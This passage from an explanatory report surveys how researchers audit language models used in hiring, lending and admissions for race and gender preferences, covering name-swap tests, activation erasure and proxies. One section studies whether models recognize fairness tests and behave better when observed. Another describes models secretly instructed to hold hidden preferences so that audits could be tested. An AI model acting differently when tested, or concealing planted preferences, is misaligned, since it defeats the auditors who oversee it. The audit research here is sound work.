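| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | White |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 | Black |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 | Black |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04 | Black |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 | Black |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | Black |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40 | Black, but not significant after correction |
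| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 | Black, but not significant after correction |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.16 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 | No significant gap |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b also showed no significant gap after correction for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the other 12 models favored women by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

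GPT-3.5-turbo came out in May 2023 and all the others in 2024 or later. Gao and his colleagues describe the difference in results as a reversal across generations, and suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then back towards it. The evidence for the recent models is strong, but only one model dates from 2023. Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, also doesn't fit the later pattern. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested it on invented university applications. The model admitted white applicants at a rate about 15 percentage points higher than Black applicants with the same qualifications.

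The net gap also understates how many individual decisions depended on a name. Llama-3.1-8B had 3,643 discordant pairs, 15% of the total. For the gap to be 3.01 points, about 2,183 of them must have favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so two-fifths favored the group that lost out overall. Some of this may be random variation between runs. The rest would mean that the model reacted to particular names in ways that had little to do with race.

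Selection-rate tests would rarely catch a 3-point gap, which fails the four-fifths rule only if the favored group's callback rate is below about 15%. Yet this gap is larger than the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers, and one model can screen applicants for many employers at once.

### A test that found no gap, and what it could have missed

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, got a different result from newer models. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. To test whether this held elsewhere, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models: Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for each judgment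 in three forms: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates.

The 36 planned tests covered every combination of three subject areas, three forms of judgment and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's). None was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The estimated gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points in favor of white names, with a margin of error from 0.5 points in favor of white names to 0.2 points in favor of Black names.

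A result like this is useful only if the test could have found a preference that was there. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted preferences by adding gaps of known size to the triage rankings, then ran their usual analysis.

| Planted gap | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
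| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The ranking penalty reported in the aid study was only 0.067 positions.

Planting a gap in the results tests the statistics but skips the step where a model reads an application and reacts to it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) planted preferences in the system itself by secretly instructing a model to favor or disfavor applicants with each of 20 characteristics, and not to reveal it. Their automated audit found 34 of the 40 preferences and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. This is closer to what an auditor of a dishonest operator needs to know, although an operator might plant a weaker preference than the researchers did.

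The second way to judge a null result is to calculate how large a preference the data still allow. An ordinary significance test asks whether the gap could be zero. An equivalence test asks whether it could be as large as some margin that the auditor fixed in advance. The largest gap the data allow, in either direction, is roughly:

bound = |estimated gap| + 1.645 × standard error

If the bound is smaller than the margin, the auditor can reject a gap as large as the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran set their margins at the gaps from the aid study. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points on the five-point scale, just below the margin of 0.090. For hiring rankings, the first sample was too small to be conclusive, so they collected another sample four times as large. The estimate became 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, which gives a bound of 0.052, below the margin of 0.067.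 They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. They did not collect more for lending and triage, where a ranking penalty as large as the published one remains possible.

So the study is better evidence that hiring preferences are small than that they are absent. Hiring ratings were slightly higher for Black names, by 0.047 points, and four of the five models leaned that way. Most of the gaps that Gao and his colleagues found were in the same direction.

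In the same rankings, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions. Relative to the spread of the results, this was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, though the data are too noisy to establish that it was larger. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first would therefore report a preference for white applicants that was caused by the list order.

Vohra and Ravikiran caught a similar mistake in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points. But their schedule had given Black names weaker applications, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. On shared applications, the wording effect fell to 0.01. A paired test avoids the problem of unequal qualifications only if the auditor assigns the names evenly across stronger and weaker applications.

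### Why the results differ

Both audits tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and his colleagues found that it favored Black names by 1.04 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap that survived correction. Newer models therefore cannot fully explain why the two audits' results differ.

The choice of applications may matter more. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 profiles in each subject area, with 40 pairs of first and last names. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only for an applicant near the cut-off, so if most of the 12 were clearly good or clearly weak, a model could have a preference that almost never changed its decisions. The small margin of error does not rule this out, because it applies to those 12 profiles and not to the applicants an employer gets. The lean towards Black names does appear in the ratings, which this problem affects less.

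The text around the application can also bring out a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with changed names, along with instructions not to discriminate. The gaps were small with a bare prompt. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11, and three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps in those three models disappeared when they were asked to reason in writing before deciding, but returned when they were then told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Where gaps emerged, they favored Black over white candidates and women over men. They persisted after the researchers cut phrases about diversity from the company text.

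Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences in the same direction when they tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. In admissions, for example, Gemma 3 12B accepted applicants with white-sounding names at a rate 5.8 percentage points lower than the same applicants with minority-sounding names. In lending, where the cue was one sentence about religious affiliation, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher.

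Other wording can have the opposite effect. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) stated each candidate's race outright and varied the job advertisement. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores that six small models gave to non-white candidates. In a separate experiment, advertisements full of words like "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's scores, though the job titles in those advertisements also differed.

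*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and finds that the result depends on which cue is used. But changing the cue does not always reveal a hidden gap. Young and Matthews suspected that models would show less bias when a prompt states a patient's race than when only a name suggests it. They tested both cues on questions about treating pain, using 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed far more from one another. Depending on the configuration, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

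An average gap of zero can also hide differences in how a system weighs qualifications. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found minimal average discrimination against minority groups, but the same signs of productivity counted for more in some groups than in others. If a degree helped members of group A more and experience helped members of group B more, the two effects could cancel out. An auditor can look for this by calculating the gap separately for applicants with and without each qualification.

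### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognizes a fairness test might behave better during it. To check whether models recognize such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When a ranking request contained the same application under four names, the models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options every time. When they had to answer in their own words, they gave a similar answer 89% of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equal in every case.

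The tied rankings cannot show whether the models hid group preferences after recognizing a test. The models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and their responses described those sets as fairness tests just as often. The instructions allowed ties, and equal ranks are the right answer for otherwise identical candidates.

To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four candidates different qualifications and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. When given the list of options, the models still called 70% of these rankings fairness tests. But they said the same of 74% of control rankings that involved no difference in race, so the option itself probably suggested the answer. The models identified only 2% of the disguised rankings as tests when they answered in their own words. Measuring whether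 models recognize tests of any kind has a similar problem. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

Models recognizing the test probably does not explain why Gao and his colleagues found gaps and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. Gao's team showed one candidate at a time, and none of the models in the other study described a single application as a fairness test without prompting. An auditor can make the test even harder to detect by submitting altered copies of real applications one by one among the ordinary ones.

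### Four ways to take the group out

Admissions economists removed a preference by setting the race coefficients in their model to zero. There are at least four ways to do something similar with software, and they do not measure the same thing.

| What the auditor does | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Changes the sign of group membership | Does the system react to this sign? |
| Deletes the sign | What does the system decide when nobody shows it the sign? |
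| Retrains the system without group information | Would a system that never learned from group membership still favor the group? |
| Erases the group from the model's internal calculations | Do decisions depend on the model's own impression of the applicant's group? |

The paired test reruns the system on the same application with only the applicant's group changed. Because nothing else differs, this test provides the most direct evidence of disparate treatment among the four methods. It does not show how applicants would fare without the preference.

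Deletion seems to supply that, but the auditor has to find out how the system treats an applicant with no sign of a group. In the screening example, if the system treats everyone without the sign as a member of A, 210 members of A and 90 members of B advance. If it treats them all as members of B, 270 and 130 advance. If its treatment is halfway between the two, 240 and 110 advance. The preference is gone in all three cases, but the total number who advance ranges from 300 to 400, so the auditor would have to adjust the cut-off before working out who gained or lost a place.

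Deleting an applicant's group also leaves other clues to it in the file. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested language models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, made up of résumés and interview transcripts. When they swapped names and pronouns, most models rated women and minority candidates moderately higher than men and white candidates. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs, selection rates for the applicants' actual groups changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained.

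An auditor can also retrain the system without the group data. For a system trained on an employer's own records, the auditor drops the group column, trains again and compares the decisions. But if recruiters favored B for years, their past decisions still reflect that preference, and the new system can learn it from other traits that distinguish B's members. Removing the column can even create a disadvantage. Jung and colleagues give the example of crime predictions that overstate women's risk when gender is left out.

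Nobody can retrain a large language model on its training text with race and sex removed. A developer can instead train an existing model to give the same answer whichever group the prompt mentions, as in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026). Such a model might learn to ignore group membership even where it should matter, as in a question about a law that treats men and women differently. The researchers therefore tested their models on 698 questions that call for equal treatment and 1,121 that call for recognizing a difference.

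### Erasing the group inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation before it answers. If the activations for Black and white applicants differ in a consistent way, researchers can find that difference and remove it while the model runs.

Karvonen and Marks did this with invented scenarios in which they knew each person's race and gender. At each layer they averaged the activations for the two races and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction, *u*, along which the races differ. For a new applicant with activations *v*, they calculated how far *v* lies along that direction and moved it to a neutral point, *m*, halfway between the two groups' averages:

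*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *m*)*u*

Here *v*·*u* is the applicant's position along the direction. If Black applicants average 4 and white applicants average 2, then *m* is 3, and the edit moves every applicant to 3 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

On real résumés with realistic company text, gaps that had reached double figures fell to less than 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. In the simpler setting, where there had been little bias to remove, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's fell by 3.7.

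This method can detect preferences that a name swap would miss. In one experiment, the researchers used résumés without names and added membership in an alumni network from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one of similar standing, such as Georgetown. The models favored candidates from the Black universities. Erasing the race and gender directions, which the researchers had found without using any college names, removed most of that gap too. Much of the college's effect therefore seems to have come from what it suggested about the applicant's race.

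Nguyen and Tan had less success with two small models. They searched for a set of directions that, when replaced, had the same effect as changing the applicant's name. Giving every applicant the average value along those directions cut Gemma 2B's measured bias by 37% to 57%. Directions found in the admissions task also helped in hiring, but the method could fail when the researchers rearranged the prompt. Telling the models not to discriminate worked less well. One instruction more than doubled Gemma's bias in hiring, and others led it to reject everyone.

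Erasing one direction may not be enough. According to *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), models spread race over several internal features, including explicit group labels and associated places and languages. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) separates the features that become active when a prompt mentions a group from those that drive the answer, since removing the first kind may not remove the second. An auditor should also check that the erasure worked. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes training a new classifier on the edited activations to see whether it can still tell the groups apart. If it can, an unchanged decision does not prove that the group was irrelevant.

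The opposite mistake is to treat any trace of race inside a model as a preference. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, Gemma 3 approved 27.3% of applicants with white names and 27.1% of those with Black names. Yet the difference between the model's activations for the two sets of names grew through almost every layer before shrinking at the last. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the activations of approved white applicants at certain middle layers, the model rejected nearly all of them.

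The researchers conclude that fair decisions can conceal a bias that could still affect the outcome. This finding is a reason to retest a model after any change, but it is weaker evidence of a present preference, because no applicant's name produces a difference 40 times its normal size. Pushing rejected applicants in either direction rarely won them approval, so a large enough disturbance may make this model more likely to reject applicants. The researchers repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect, but those differences were also smaller before the test, so the comparison is inconclusive.

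A preference may also come from something other than the model's representation of race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction that tracks expertise and shows that pushing a model along it changes how many candidates the model hires. An auditor could run the same résumé under different names and compare positions along that direction. If a name raises the model's estimate of expertise, that shows how the preference enters the decision.

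All of this requires access to the model's internal calculations. Outsiders have that access for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but auditors of most commercial models would need the developer's cooperation.

### Do names signal race or class?

A name can suggest a person's race and also how rich or educated their parents were. Suppose a system advances 52% of applicants whose names suggest well-off families and 48% of those whose names suggest poor ones, whatever their race. If the auditor picks only white names that suggest well-off families and only Black names that suggest poor ones, the test will show a 4-point preference for white applicants, even though the system is responding to class.

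Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their names have this problem. Leaving out each pair of names in turn moved their main estimates by no more than 0.02 standard deviations, so no single name was responsible for the results. But this check can't detect a difference in class that runs through the whole list. To deal with that, the auditor should use names that suggest rich and poor families within each race, and compare Black and white names of the same class.

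The objection also applies better to some results than others. If the Black names in these studies suggest poorer families, a bias against the poor could explain GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names. Class could explain later models' preference for Black names only if those models gave poorer applicants an advantage, as Harvard did.

Stating the applicant's race outright avoids confusing race with class, but the system may answer more cautiously. Karvonen and Marks's college experiment offers another check, because erasing race removed most of the gap. However, they used names, among other signs, to find the race direction they erased, so that direction may also encode some class information. The best evidence would be a gap that appears with several unrelated cues to race and shrinks when the auditor erases race.

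The objection that a name may have suggested poverty rather than race is a poor defense for an employer. An applicant's name has no bearing on the job, so a system that decides differently because of it is making a mistake either way. But the auditor can conclude that the system has a racial preference only if it reacted to race.

### Testing the system that people actually use

None of these studies tested an employer's working system. The researchers wrote their own prompts for publicly available models, while an employer's system adds its own instructions, job requirements, cut-offs and often other software that runs before or after the model. A hidden preference could be in any of these. If an operator secretly instructs a model to favor group B, testing the same model with the auditor's instructions will not detect that preference.

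Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) argue in *Can AI Judge You?* that an audit should test the whole configured system. They tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste. But the form of the question changed how well the models judged qualifications. Numerical scores generally distinguished stronger from weaker résumés better than pass-or-fail decisions did, and when a model chose between two candidates, the order in which they appeared affected the choice. An employer who switches from scores to head-to-head comparisons is therefore in effect using a different system.

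The most realistic test would therefore use the operator's own setup and its recent applicants. The auditor takes a random sample of real applications, makes a copy of each with the group changed, and runs both through the version of the model, instructions and cut-off in use. Where applicants compete for places, the auditor replaces the original with the copy, keeps the rest of the pool the same, and randomizes the order of applicants. Because the applicants are real, the sample has a realistic share of people near the cut-off, so the gap between the results for the originals and the copies estimates how many actual decisions the preference changes.

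Such a test is valid only for the version the auditor ran. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, so an operator who replaces one model with another needs a new test. The auditor should also ask the operator to keep a copy of each version it has used. Without a copy, the auditor could not rerun an old version and would have only the same kind of records that the economists had at Harvard.

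## Proxies that carry group membership without naming it

In statistics, a proxy is a recorded feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. A paired test that changes only an applicant's name shows whether a system reacts to the name, but not whether it favors the same group through a proxy elsewhere on the application, such as a club, a neighborhood or a choice of words.

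Most information on an application is a proxy for group membership to some degree, so a feature's correlation with race or sex proves little by itself. An auditor also has to find out why the feature affects the decision.

A decision-maker may use a feature because it reveals group membership. In a June 2026 letter about the medical school at UC Davis, the Justice Department (2026) quotes an associate dean of admissions who described the school's approach as class-based affirmative action, said that class struggles have "a huge overlap with race," and added, "that's how we skirted" the issue. If the department has understood the remark correctly, the school gave credit for disadvantage partly to select by race. UC Davis (2026) strongly disagrees that its admissions practices are discriminatory.

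A lender, by contrast, looks at income because it predicts repayment. Income also correlates with race, but the lender would want to know it even without that correlation.

A feature can also predict performance and reveal group membership at the same time. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a college whose algorithm considers which high school each applicant attended. The school may help predict grades, but if 20% of applicants come from segregated schools, it also identifies the race of those applicants almost perfectly.

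### An organization that half of group B lists

Suppose the screening system is not given applicants' groups. It bases each applicant's chance of selection on qualification, and adds 22.2 percentage points if the applicant lists a certain organization. In each qualification band, 50% of group B's applicants and 5% of group A's list that organization.

| Band | Chance without the organization | Chance with it | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B |
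|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highly qualified | 58.9% | 81.1% | 60% | 70% |
| Less qualified | 8.9% | 31.1% | 10% | 20% |

The selection rates are the same as in the original example. In each band, B's advantage is the bonus multiplied by the difference in membership rates: 22.2 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 10 points.

Three competent auditors could now disagree. One runs a linear regression that controls only for qualification and finds a 10-point preference for B. Another also controls for the organization and finds no preference, because the system treats applicants who list it the same whether they belong to A or B. The third changes the names on the résumés, sees no change in the decisions, and also finds no preference.

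The auditors' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about which applicants are equal. That matters because a group preference means a higher chance of selection than otherwise equal applicants have. If membership in the organization makes someone a better candidate, the auditor who left it out has exaggerated the preference. If membership has nothing to do with the job, controlling for it hides the preference, as a tainted control would.

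### What would settle the disagreement

The auditor learns most by checking, within each group, whether members of the organization do the job better than non-members in the same band. The check should be done within each group because a feature can predict an outcome merely by revealing who belongs to a group.

Fagan gives the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they hold. Together, these two facts explain all the variation in default risk. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the two facts lose all their predictive power. They had predicted default only because they revealed who was divorced, and federal law forbids lenders to deny credit because of marital status.

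An auditor can treat the organization the same way by fitting a model of job performance with and without the applicant's group. If the weight on membership in the organization disappears once the model includes the group, membership was only a proxy for the group. If the weight doesn't change, membership predicts performance independently of the group. A weight that shrinks but doesn't disappear suggests that membership does both.

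The size of the bonus matters too. Suppose highly qualified applicants are 60 points more likely to do the job well than less qualified ones, and the system gives them a 50-point better chance of advancing. At that rate, a feature would have to make good performance about 27 points more likely to justify a 22.2-point bonus. If members of the organization are only 12 points more likely to do well, the same rate justifies a bonus of 10 points. The other 12.2 points, which account for about 5.5 points of B's 10-point advantage, need a different explanation.

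The auditor can also look for a counterpart organization with the same entry requirements and activities, listed by, say, half of A's applicants and 5% of B's. A system that rewarded membership for its own sake would reward both organizations equally, and the gap within each band would vanish. If only B's organization earns the bonus, job relevance is a poor explanation. The auditor can test this directly by swapping one organization for the other on otherwise identical résumés, much as Karvonen and Marks did with alumni networks.

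Even good evidence that members perform better doesn't reveal why the operator chose the feature. An operator who wanted to favor B could search through dozens of useful features and keep the ones that B's members happen to have.

### What a résumé reveals without a name

An organization listed on a résumé takes up one line, so an auditor can find it and test its effect. But a language model reads the whole résumé, where clues to the applicant's group can be spread across many sentences.

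Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine open-weight models on 620 invented résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. They wrote 20 basic résumés and made 31 versions of each, changing only a closing section about community involvement, activities and interests. One version had no cues about the applicant's background, and the other 30 had explicit or faint cues pointing to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Every résumé listed English as the only language.

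The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time overall, and every time when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models. Random guessing among the five backgrounds would be right 20% of the time, so some models picked up hints that others missed.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 18 models, using anonymized résumés for jobs in Singapore. Those models also identified ethnicity and sex very accurately. The researchers then removed hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages, in that order. For Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the score for identifying ethnicity stayed near its maximum of 1 until they removed languages, then fell to 0.13. They concluded that languages reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities reveal sex. But because they removed languages last, the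 test could not show how much the other clues reveal about ethnicity on their own. Chen and Xiao's experiment shows that those clues can reveal a great deal, so an employer can't solve the problem just by deleting the languages field.

Both teams planted the clues themselves. Tan and colleagues used stereotypes, such as building custom computers for men and baking pastries for women. High scores on such résumés show that models have learned the stereotypes, but real applicants may be harder to classify. The Texas teaching study by Gaebler and colleagues is better evidence about real applications. In that study, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender after the researchers removed the obvious signs.

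AI writing tools can add clues that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had five models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles. Each model wrote up every profile under 40 male and female names, some German and some Turkish. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. A classifier that looked only at which words appeared could still reliably tell résumés written for men's names from those written for women's, because the models differed by gender in how often they chose one gender-neutral word over another with the same meaning. The signs of ethnicity were much weaker.

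A model that can infer an applicant's group does not necessarily use that information. When Chen and Xiao's models scored the résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Their shortlisting test is less informative, because every résumé met all the mandatory requirements and most models advanced everyone.

Tan and colleagues found unequal outcomes that favored résumés with clues associated with Chinese and white men. They gave their résumés small weaknesses, which left the scores more room to vary. But one of their measures counts how often a version gets the highest score for a job. A version that falls one point short counts as a loss, so a tiny difference in scores can look like a large difference in opportunity.

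The format of the test can create an apparent preference. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés and forbade ties, the models appeared to select minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo versions, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

An auditor should test whether a system acts on the group membership it can infer by using several cues that have nothing in common except the group. If the system rewards membership in one organization associated with group B, it might be responding to a real skill that members tend to have. If it also rewards a neighborhood, a festival and a sport associated with B, but ignores the equivalents for group A, the group itself becomes the more likely explanation. Testing only one cue could also miss a preference,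 since models can respond differently to different cues for the same group.

### Essays about race

The Supreme Court addressed proxies in the SFFA decision. It let universities consider essays in which applicants describe, for example, facing discrimination or drawing inspiration from their race, but warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly." Fagan illustrates the distinction with a Native American applicant who writes about overcoming discrimination. The university may reward the courage the essay shows, since applicants of any race can show courage, but it may not reward the applicant's ancestry or assume that Native Americans are courageous.

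Earlier decisions also depended on the reason for a rule. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Court let stand a zoning rule against multifamily housing despite its unequal racial effects, because there was no proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993), it observed that "a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." If a rule targets something that almost only one group does, and has no other sensible reason to, a court can presume that it targets the group. In the screening example, 200 of the 230 applicants who list the organization belong to B. If membership has nothing to do with the job, then by the same reasoning the bonus begins to look like a preference for B.

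In an August letter to Duke's law school, the Justice Department (2026) alleged that the school used essay prompts, first-generation college status and Pell grants, which go to low-income students, as proxies for race. The department cites templates with instructions for reviewers to tag short answers with labels such as "Diversity/Services" and to consider an applicant's background when judging a weaker academic record. It also quotes an email about favoring applicants committed to the rule of law and democratic institutions, "possibly helping our diversity goals."

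Duke's written policies, however, state that reviewers do not see data on applicants' race and that the school will not monitor the racial makeup of the class while making decisions. The school responded that it was reviewing the letter and was committed to following the law, according to the Associated Press' *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026).

The emails bear on why Duke chose its criteria, which admissions data alone cannot show, but they are ambiguous. In a 2024 memo, the admissions dean counted the Latino, Black and Asian students in the entering class, then set the goal of "developing effective race-neutral admissions policies." The department treats this as part of a plan to select by race through other means. The memo could equally describe a school that hoped for a diverse class and was trying to obey the ruling. Fagan notes that the law on pursuing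 racial diversity through neutral criteria is less settled than, for example, the law on minimizing credit risk.

The department's statistics do not resolve the ambiguity. The department calculates that in 2025 Duke's use of race made a Black applicant roughly 3.5 times as likely to be admitted as an Asian applicant with similar academic credentials. The model it describes accounts for LSAT scores, undergraduate grades and race. Like the regression that leaves out the organization, such a model would count any credit for first-generation status as part of the racial gap if more Black applicants received it.

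The department also asserts that race-neutral considerations cannot explain the preferences, but its letter contains no results from a model that includes those considerations. Adding first-generation status, Pell grants and the reviewers' tags to the model would show how much of the gap the alleged proxies explain. If the gap disappeared, the case would depend on why Duke adopted those criteria. If most of it remained, the proxies the department named could not be the main explanation.

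The Justice Department alleges that essay prompts at UCLA's law school "are designed to elicit information about race," and that staff at events such as a "Diversity Admissions Open House" told prospective applicants how to reveal their race in their answers. The school replied that its review is merit-based and considers each applicant's achievements and experiences (Hollingsworth, *Justice Department finds UCLA law school illegally used race in admissions*, 2026), and that it is committed to following state and federal law (Daily Bruin, *DOJ accuses UCLA School of Law of racially discriminating in admissions processes*, 2026). The government made similar claims about essays at Berkeley's law school, and the university disputed them (Washington Examiner, *UC Berkeley Law discriminated in admissions, Trump administration finds*, 2026).

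The Supreme Court expected some applicants to mention race in their essays, so a prompt that leads them to do so creates a preference only if readers give an essay more credit because of the race it reveals. That is hard to establish with human readers, who cannot forget an essay and read it afresh. If an AI system scores the essays, an auditor can take an essay about courage, change the writer's race or replace racial discrimination with another hardship of similar severity, and compare the scores. Some essays will stop making sense after the change, and the auditor would have to leave those out.

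### Proposed limits on proxy power

Fagan argues that the law has no clear test for when a proxy is too strong. Banning all proxies would exclude most of the information that selectors legitimately use, so Fagan would ban only near-perfect substitutes for group membership that a decision-maker could easily do without. If a college knows that an applicant's high school reveals race, and could predict grades equally well from test scores and transcripts, it has little innocent reason to keep considering the school.

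Fagan's main proposal is to compare models that work equally well and require the one with the least proxy power. Suppose an employer's algorithm picks 60 men and 40 women when it considers applicants' college majors, and 50 of each when it doesn't. If the projected profit is $20 million either way, the employer would have to stop considering majors.

The remaining rule would ignore differences between models below a set threshold, perhaps 5%, so that courts would not have to choose between models too similar to tell apart reliably.

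Fagan suggests measuring proxy power with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. If a lending model explains 65% of the variation in repayment, and adding race raises this to 70%, Fagan treats the extra 5 percentage points as the part that race explains in that model.

This calculation can miss the strongest proxies. In Fagan's divorce example, the two stand-ins already explain everything, so adding marital status would not raise R². The screening system would also pass despite B's 10-point advantage, because the applicant's group explains nothing more once a model of the system's decisions includes qualification and the organization. An increase in R² measures what the group adds beyond the proxies, but an auditor wants to know how much of the group's influence the proxies already carry. Fagan also describes combining a feature's correlation with the group and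 that feature's importance to the outcome, which is closer to multiplying the organization's bonus by the difference in membership.

Under the comparative rule, Fagan argues, a lawmaker should also ask whether a less discriminatory tool is available, whatever the operator's motives. This makes the rule better suited to disparate-impact cases than to finding secret favoritism, because an operator could deliberately use a weak proxy and stay under the cap. The comparison also requires a measurable goal, and nobody can say which of two models better serves Harvard's aim of training future leaders.

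Fagan argues that if a proxy does nothing except screen for a group, an operator who knows this and keeps using it is discriminating. An auditor who suspects favoritism can therefore tell the operator that a feature adds nothing to accuracy, then see whether the operator removes it.

### Separating a proxy from the group it stands for

Leaving applicants' groups out of a system's training data can make a proxy stronger. Suppose recruiters gave members of B a direct 10-point advantage for years and ignored membership in the organization. An employer then trains a new system on their decisions but leaves out the applicants' groups. A linear regression on these data gives the organization's members a bonus of about 5.8 points, because membership helps predict whom the recruiters favored. Since B's membership rate is 45 percentage points higher than A's, the new system still prefers B by about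 2.6 points within each band. With more proxies, it could recover more of the original 10 points.

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy in 2011. The analyst first fits the model with the group included:

chance = *a* + *b* × (highly qualified) + *c* × (lists the organization) + *d* × (member of B)

For the recruiters' decisions, *c* is 0 and *d* is 10 points, so the group's effect is no longer attributed to the organization. The analyst then gives every applicant the average value of the group term, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points because 40% of applicants belong to B. Highly qualified applicants now have a 64% chance of advancing, and less qualified ones have a 14% chance. The system still advances 340 people, 234 from A and 106 from B.

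This works only if the group term captures the preference. If the recruiters had instead rewarded the organization itself, fitting the model would give a *c* of 22.2 points and a *d* of 0. Averaging out the group would then change nothing, so B would keep its 10-point advantage. A dishonest operator could exploit this by rewarding a proxy directly. If members did the job no better than others, training the system on job performance instead of past decisions would remove the bonus, unless supervisors had also favored members.

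A strong proxy's effect is also hard to separate from the group's. If 95% of B and 5% of A listed the organization, including it in the model would make the standard error of the group effect about 2.2 times as large. If all of B and none of A listed it, no regression could separate the two effects.

When groups really differ in the outcome, averaging makes predictions less accurate, as when crime predictions that ignore sex overstate women's risk. The person using the method has to decide whether that loss of accuracy is legally and morally acceptable.

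Pope and Sydnor's method may also face a legal challenge because it uses race or sex during training. Fagan cites some scholars who think race-aware corrections need the same justification as affirmative action, and others who think some corrections do not count as discrimination. One argument for the method is that an applicant's own group never affects his or her score.

A large language model has no single coefficient for group membership that an analyst could average out. An employer could apply the method to a simpler model that combines the language model's ratings with other information, but bias in those ratings might remain. The employer would also need to know the group of every applicant in the training data.

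## Auditing when the protected group is not recorded

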